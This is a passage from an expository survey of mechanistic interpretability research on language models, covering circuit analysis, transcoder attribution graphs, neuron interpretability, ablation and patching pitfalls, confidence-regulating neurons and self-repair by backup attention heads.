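Part of this account comes from studying heads alone. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's copying weights and ranked the tokens the result favoured. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. But this test cannot explain why a name mover copies "Mary" rather than "John". That depends on a signal from the S-inhibition heads, which depends in turn on the heads that detected the repeat.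 The researchers established these links by patching. They changed what one class of heads passed to the next and checked whether the later heads attended to different words.

They then ran the circuit with every other attention head fixed at its average output. The gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" was 87% as large as in the intact model. They also tested the circuit for completeness, meaning that it and the intact model respond alike when the same heads are removed from both, and minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit contributes. The results on all three criteria supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. The experiments left the MLP blocks running normally, so the circuit explains how information about the names moves between positions but explains little about how the MLP blocks process it.

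### Circuit tracing

Mapping the indirect-object circuit took a long series of experiments on one small model. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for drawing a similar diagram for almost any single prompt in a much larger model. The method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with parts that are easier to interpret.

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. Its units are called features, and a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.

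The replacement is inexact, so the researchers make a corrected version for the prompt they want to explain. They run the original model and record its normalisation factors and its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each head draws on each position. In the corrected version, they hold both at the recorded values and add error terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. The corrected version gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt.

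Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the remaining connections linear. The input to a feature $t$ becomes a plain sum,

$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier item $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its direct connection to $t$ on this prompt, and $b_t$ is a constant. The attribution graph is a diagram of these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers, and each arrow represents one term $a_s w_{s \to t}$. A pruning step removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer. The direct contributions pass Wimsatt's test of having no cooperation or inhibition among them, but only because the method has frozen the main source of it.

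One graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate others that favour the answer "Austin". A weaker connection runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". If the graph is right, the model identifies the state on the way to the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

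That intervention is strong evidence for the Texas step, since a model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin should not have switched to California's capital. But Anthropic's researchers also reported that, without the error terms, their best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head drew on one position and not another. An attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" could show "Sally" reaching the output, but not how the induction head found it.

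A transcoder's features may also not correspond to anything in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the features active in late layers closely match single neurons of the original MLP block. Only those features had a stable counterpart in the block. The others varied more between training runs and had moved less from their random starting values. An attribution graph built from such features may predict the answer correctly while dividing the computation differently from the original model.

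One response is to trace circuits through the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small groups of neurons for the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. So the intermediate step does not depend on the choice of transcoder features. Using neurons also removes the need for a replacement model, though a neuron may still be hard to describe.

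### Transformers trained to be readable

Ordinary training does not reward separable parts, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). They forced nearly all of the weights in small language models to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, they then removed as many components as they could while the model still did the task well. They removed a component by replacing its activity with its average.

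One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In an early MLP block, one neuron is active on both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when researchers ablated everything except these components, but not when they removed only these components.

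A circuit that small also lets researchers predict failures. In a task with nested lists, the model works out the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. This is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a good score on the original prompts, because they derived the error from the mechanism before looking for it.

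Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar general performance. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the models larger improved the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times more. Nobody is likely to build a leading model this way because it would take so much computation, so the result is mainly evidence that a network can perform real language tasks with parts that interact very little.

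These models are also easier to interpret with automated tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes explanations and tests them on new prompts. The system examined 4,096 neurons in one of OpenAI's sparse models and found neurons that marked each of 16 categories of text, often with effects ten times as large as those of sparse-autoencoder features. Its explanations predicted the neurons' activity with 75% accuracy. The autoencoder features came from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse weights.

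### Goodfire's case for single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped explain the curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that ordinary neurons are already readable, which would make much of this extra machinery unnecessary. The essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examines a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and others had presented it in 2020 as a textbook case of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. The new interpretation is that it responds to V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

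Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear mixed began by responding to one pattern and grew to respond to related ones. A neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what one counts as a single job.

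Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. A better comparison uses the model from the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is what counts as a meaning.

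In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in ways that depend less on that judgement. They ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every forward pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage as opposed to random text. Activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

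These results are good evidence that many neurons have functions that can be described. The simulation test is the strongest evidence because it measures whether the description captures what the model uses. The results are weaker evidence that a neuron can be understood in isolation, because Tigges and colleagues identified a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

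A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still have a single effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that what a neuron added to the residual stream combined two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which is missing from an automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron.

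Cataloguing a model's neurons would still leave most of its computation unexplained. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. That can be true even if 90% of neurons have a clear label, because Hilton's figure concerns what the network does with all its neurons together.

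### What made these parts explainable

All the detailed successes involve a narrow task. The indirect-object circuit handles one type of sentence, and an attribution graph covers one prompt. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, explains why researchers like this task. The answer is a single token, so scoring is easy, and researchers can vary the names, places and objects one at a time. The model gets about 80% of prompts right, so they can also compare failures with successes. Most uses of language models lack these advantages. For example, a request for legal advice has no single correct token, and no template covers all the ways of asking.

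The parts also had few strong interactions with the rest of the network, though for different reasons. Curve detectors come early and depend on only a few layers. An induction head depends on one particular kind of attention head. OpenAI removed most of the possible interactions during training, while Anthropic's method holds many of them fixed during the analysis. We can learn less about ordinary models from these last two cases, because the researchers created some of the separation themselves.

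Components were also easier to explain when researchers knew what read their output. Name movers write almost directly to the final scores, so their effect is easy to interpret. The S-inhibition heads make sense only because the name movers read their signal. Without this knowledge, researchers can misinterpret what they find, as Cammarata's essay describes. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the example became standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

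Finally, each convincing explanation survived an intervention that could have refuted it. Researchers rebuilt the curve detectors, cut the indirect-object circuit off from the other heads, and replaced Texas with California. The V-shape interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is easier to grasp than the Texas step but has less support, because it rests mainly on the images that activate or inhibit the neuron.

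Researchers chose most of these cases because they looked tractable, so none gives a fair estimate of how often a part can be explained on its own. Anthropic's success on about a quarter of prompts comes closer, but its researchers chose the prompts and counted a graph as a success if it gave them some insight, even when much of the computation remained unexplained.

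## Does a component's activity show what it does?

Researchers usually start studying a component by recording its activity, because this takes little compute and leaves the model running normally. They may find a real pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron does. The neuron may also respond to things their dataset didn't include, or the rest of the network may make little use of its response.

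Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that finding information in a component does not show that later computation uses it, and that showing the component matters does not show what job it does. Neuroscientists met the same difficulty. They can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it.

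### Three features in two neurons

One possible reason why many neurons are polysemantic, or respond to several apparently unrelated things, is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in three features by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are song titles, dates and computer code:

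$$f_{\text{song}} = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad f_{\text{date}} = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad f_{\text{code}} = (0,\ -1)$$

The two numbers are the activities of neurons 1 and 2. If a text contains several of the features, their vectors add up. A later component can test for a feature by multiplying each activity by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| Features in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for song | Reading for date | Reading for code |
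|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song title | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Date | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Song title and date | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the text contains one feature, the later component identifies it correctly if it ignores negative readings. When the text contains two, the component detects both at half strength. When it contains all three, they cancel out and the component detects none of them. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

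Neuron 2 is equally active for a song title and a date, so its activity alone cannot distinguish them, although the activity of both neurons together can. Someone who tested Neuron 2 only on texts about music and programming would conclude that it detects song titles, and testing it on more texts of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. A network with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron, but it could also represent the features along diagonal directions, so that each neuron responds to both.

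### A BERT neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a case much like neuron 2 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Researchers who used only one of these datasets could have labeled the neuron confidently, but each dataset would have led them to a different label.

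Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, did as well as individual neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a neuron as a unit.

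Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions, and within a region, sentences with similar meanings are close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic, and a new dataset gives a different set of neighbours. Some patterns were less fragile. For instance, "quick" became steadily less common in the Quora questions as activity in neuron 275 rose. But many such trends appeared in one dataset and not in another.

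The study used "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. Later research usually uses the word for a unit inside an MLP block. Each of these units has its own nonlinear function, so there is more reason to expect it to have its own meaning. The result for random directions may therefore not apply to MLP neurons, but relying on one dataset is still risky. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that researchers can reduce this risk by using varied text and choosing neurons that promote one specific next token. It concedes that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if its strongest activity occurred only in one kind of text.

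Attention heads raise a similar problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that one head uses to choose which positions to attend to. When they kept only four dimensions, the model's predictions barely changed on bracket structures like those in its training data. On new structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. An explanation based on those four dimensions would have missed whatever the head used to handle unfamiliar input.

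### Selective neurons and important neurons

Even a correct label may describe something that the network hardly needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They scored each unit's preference for one class of image with an index borrowed from neuroscience,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

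where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In a larger network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for whole classes, such as "cat", and not for simpler features, such as a curve at one angle.

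Removing one unit at a time can also hide that unit's importance if other units carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment that removed more and more units together and suggested that selectivity was beneficial after all. A unit's importance may also change during training. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selective units are important for learning in the first few passes through the training data. A test on the finished network could not detect this.

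Most recent experiments have removed groups of neurons, and some have found that selective neurons do matter. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that distinguish between senses of a word, such as the two meanings of "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing similar groups that did not distinguish the senses. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the effect was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large, and the absolute effects were small at every size. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found that a model needed its face-selective units to recognise faces, and that artificially activating 15% of them made it report a face in nearly every image. However, its designers built it so that units that respond to similar things lie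 close together, as in the brain, and ordinary models lack this layout.

The method of choosing the neurons makes a large difference. One method picks those most active on the material of interest. Another estimates how much the model's error would change if each neuron's activity changed, and picks those with the largest estimates. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared the two methods for neurons associated with Chinese or English and found that they ranked the neurons differently. With neurons chosen by estimated effect, ablating the Chinese ones hurt the model's Chinese more than its English in all 17 models. Whether a model also had distinct English neurons, and how clean the separation was, depended on the method.

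*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also selected neurons by their estimated effect, using 46 tasks and six models. Ablating the neurons chosen for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Without these neurons, models made grammatical errors but could still reason. This is strong evidence that groups of neurons have specialised roles, but little evidence on whether those groups could have been found from activity alone.

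Ablating a single neuron may have effects too small to measure. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a model whose MLP blocks perform something like logical operations. Some units had readable functions, yet ablating any one of them hardly changed the predictions, because many units carried each feature. A unit's activity was good evidence that the model was using the feature, even though the model could do without that unit.

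*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how removing MLP neurons from a model with 250,880 of them affected its predictions of its own step-by-step reasoning. Removing one neuron typically changed the predictions about a quarter as much as a disturbance the size of a rounding error would. For groups of 100 neurons, adding up the individual effects gave the wrong direction for the group's effect in 90% of cases. Interactions among the neurons may explain this, but a sum of 100 effects too small to measure would be unreliable anyway. Averaging the effects over a large amount of text could also hide a neuron that matters greatly on a few prompts.

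### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have a large effect that their own output doesn't reveal. A researcher can predict which tokens a neuron in the last layer promotes by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that produces the logits. For a few neurons, this calculation shows almost no effect on the tokens, although their weights are unusually large. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

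Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that entropy neurons act through the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits. These neurons write to the stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output increases the stream's length, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and shrinks all the other contributions.

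A simplified example has the normalisation divide the stream by its length. Suppose the stream consists of a vector of length 6 that favours "Rome", and the resulting gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" is 5. A confidence neuron now adds a vector of length 8, at right angles to the first, in a direction that the logit matrix ignores. The total length becomes

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$$

so the part that favours "Rome" shrinks to 6/10 of its former size after normalisation, and the gap falls from 5 to 3. If the model is choosing only between the two cities, the probability of "Rome" drops from 99.3% to 95.3%. The neuron has made the model less confident without favouring Paris.

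To test the mechanism in GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the replacement had about the same effect either way. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in several other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

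Components earlier in the network drive these neurons. When a passage repeats, induction heads let the model predict the next token with great confidence, and one confidence neuron becomes more active. Holding the neuron's activity at its earlier average cut the model's uncertainty by up to 70%, and disabling the main induction head made the neuron much less active. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, adding a small error when the model's confident prediction is right and preventing a large one when it is wrong.

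Stolfo and colleagues also describe a neuron that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet moves the model's predictions closer to ordinary word frequencies. Its weights alone would suggest the opposite effect. Nobody could learn the actual effect by studying only the neuron, because it depends on the rest of the model being biased towards predicting common tokens more often than they occur.

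A year later, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation, the component these neurons act through, from GPT-2 models. They removed it one step at a time, with a little further training after each step. The models predicted text almost as well as before, but the confidence neurons were inactive. The researchers also measured the error from treating normalisation as fixed, a common shortcut. In the original GPT-2 small, the shortcut misestimated attention heads' direct effects on the correct token by an average of 49% of their size. In the model without normalisation, the error was zero. Anthropic's attribution graphs also treat normalisation as fixed, so they would presumably show little of a confidence neuron's main effect.

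Confidence neurons do not fully explain a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the later stages of training that turn them into assistants. The two versions had largely the same confidence neurons with very similar weights, so these neurons could not account for their difference in confidence.

### Directions that work only when patched

If features are directions, it makes sense to patch a direction instead of a whole component. The researcher takes a component's activity $h$ on one input and changes only the part that lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, so that it matches the activity $h'$ on another input:

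$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

If replacing a model's activation along one direction with its value from another input makes the model behave as though it had received that input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be false.

Their example is a network that copies a number. It takes an input $x$, sets three hidden units to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, and the second has a weight of 2 but is always zero. Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$.

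1. The hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ for input 1 and $(5, 0, 5)$ for input 5.
2. Along $v$, these measure $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The whole difference of $4/\sqrt{2}$ comes from the first unit.
3. The patch adds this difference along $v$, which raises the first unit by 2 and the second by 2. The hidden units become $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

The network gives the output it would give for an input of 5, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant unit let that difference affect the output. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output.

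Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from one of the names, partly by using its position in the sentence. The researchers used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find directions that would reverse this signal when patched. They searched an MLP block that lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little to the task, and the residual stream just after it. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that later components could read.

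| What they patched | Reduction in the gap between the names | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The block's entire activity | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name came out ahead on average.)

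The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the rest of the model doesn't use, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model answer correctly. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, which makes it unlikely that the search had found something the model had learned.

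Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the unread part of a direction as an ordinary result of spreading information over many neurons, since nothing keeps the activity that inputs produce out of directions that later components don't read. The toy copying network can also be described with the axes of its hidden units rotated, and the supposedly illusory direction then becomes the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this about the toy network, but reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate components.

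Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third unit, which clearly carries the signal, and found that its readable part moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the readable part is a vector shorter than 1, and they did not rescale it to length 1 before patching. With the rescaled vector, the output is 5. The illusory direction would also pass the rescaled test, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test detects the illusion, although it does show how the illusion could arise.

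Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. They judge an explanation by how often it correctly predicts the model's answer after a patch. By that standard, the MLP direction fails, scoring about 4%, whereas they got 70% for the residual stream. A patch can reduce the gap by 50% without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues think a reduction of that size still matters, because several components often share a signal and three like this one would together change the answer.

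The two groups largely agree that in GPT-2 the position signal is in the residual stream and the MLP block hardly carries it. They disagree about whether a partial effect like the MLP direction's would mislead a careful researcher. It could mislead a researcher who looked only at the gap, but patching the whole block is an easy way to check.

### Yavuz's twelve neurons

A much smaller experiment raises a related problem with ablation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal hurt performance most. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. A reader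 might conclude that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then set the same neurons to the values they had on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the question. A typical neuron had an activity of about 2.5 and differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing a neuron therefore changed its activity about 20 times as much as swapping in another question's value. The model depended on the neurons' steady output, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

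Setting a neuron to zero removes both its steady output and the part that varies with the question. A control that zeroes random neurons shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others, but not which part of their output matters. Swapping in values from similar inputs keeps the steady output and changes only the rest. However, all the replacement values came from capital questions, so the neurons could still carry information that those questions share, such as the fact that there are two options to choose from.

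A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. Cammarata's essay for Goodfire had described removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, after which the model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried something similar in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the film's main character, which a model can answer only by working out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activity on the simpler question of who the main character is. Over a set of such questions, the answer then began with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 cases for both Qwen and Llama, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma. Patching random neurons never changed an answer.

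These neurons responded to the content of the question. The same group had a much weaker effect on questions about other subjects, even when given activity from the matching simpler question. But giving the neurons values from an unrelated two-step question also typically cut the margin by 85 to 92%, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

The group was also larger than necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons and found that four were enough to make Qwen prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change it alone. The choice of 12 neurons therefore reflects the experiment's design as much as the model's mechanism.

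Yavuz's study covers at most 11 two-step questions per model and uses one random group for each. It changes activity only at the last token of the prompt. It does not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, which are in a model about 20 times as large and may behave differently. The capital-city result needs less data, because a single group that passes the random-neuron control without carrying detectable information about the question shows that the control is insufficient.

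## What does removing a component reveal about its role?

After finding that a component is active on some input, researchers often remove it to see whether the model needs it. This test can mislead. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing the neurons removed a steady output, which made the neurons look as if they carried facts. The test can also easily understate a component's role. A component may contribute a lot to the intact model's output, yet removing it may make almost no difference because other components compensate.

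### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case is the indirect-object circuit, which makes the model favor "Mary" over "John". Eight backup heads can take over from its three name-mover heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set these heads to zero and measured the margin between the two names' scores, which averages 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each head alone | Effect of removing them together |
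|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers reduces the model's margin by only 11%, so that result alone would make them seem unimportant. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. If we treat each group as a single component, the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − (0.28 + 0.30) = 0.72.

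The residual stream is a sum, so each head's direct contribution to the margin can be read off before and after the removal.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | Direct contribution without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups therefore supply only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from heads whose combined effect had favoured "John" but no longer does. These heads include the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

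To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

Neuroscientists have also combined single and joint removals. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers briefly silenced a planning area in the brains of mice that were preparing a movement. Activity soon recovered when they silenced the area on one side, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. The contrast suggests that either side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

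### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs on other tasks and in models other than GPT-2. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and replaced a whole attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, while most of the others barely changed. Late MLP blocks, which had been lowering the score of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation.

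DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the redundancy here.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

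where both changes concern the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation for the name movers gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, or 89% of what they contributed.

Few heads come close to that figure. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They also found some self-repair after removing last-layer heads in models where only layer normalisation follows those heads, so no later head or neuron could have responded.

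Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number ($S'$ instead of $S$) and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons that cancel part of a head's output, and cancel less when the head is removed. The neurons involved varied by prompt, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

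### Removing the main heads first

A joint ablation reveals backups only if the researcher already knows where to look, and GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, tests each candidate twice. It measures how much removing the candidate changes the output of the intact model, and how much it changes the output after the name movers have gone. The score is the difference:

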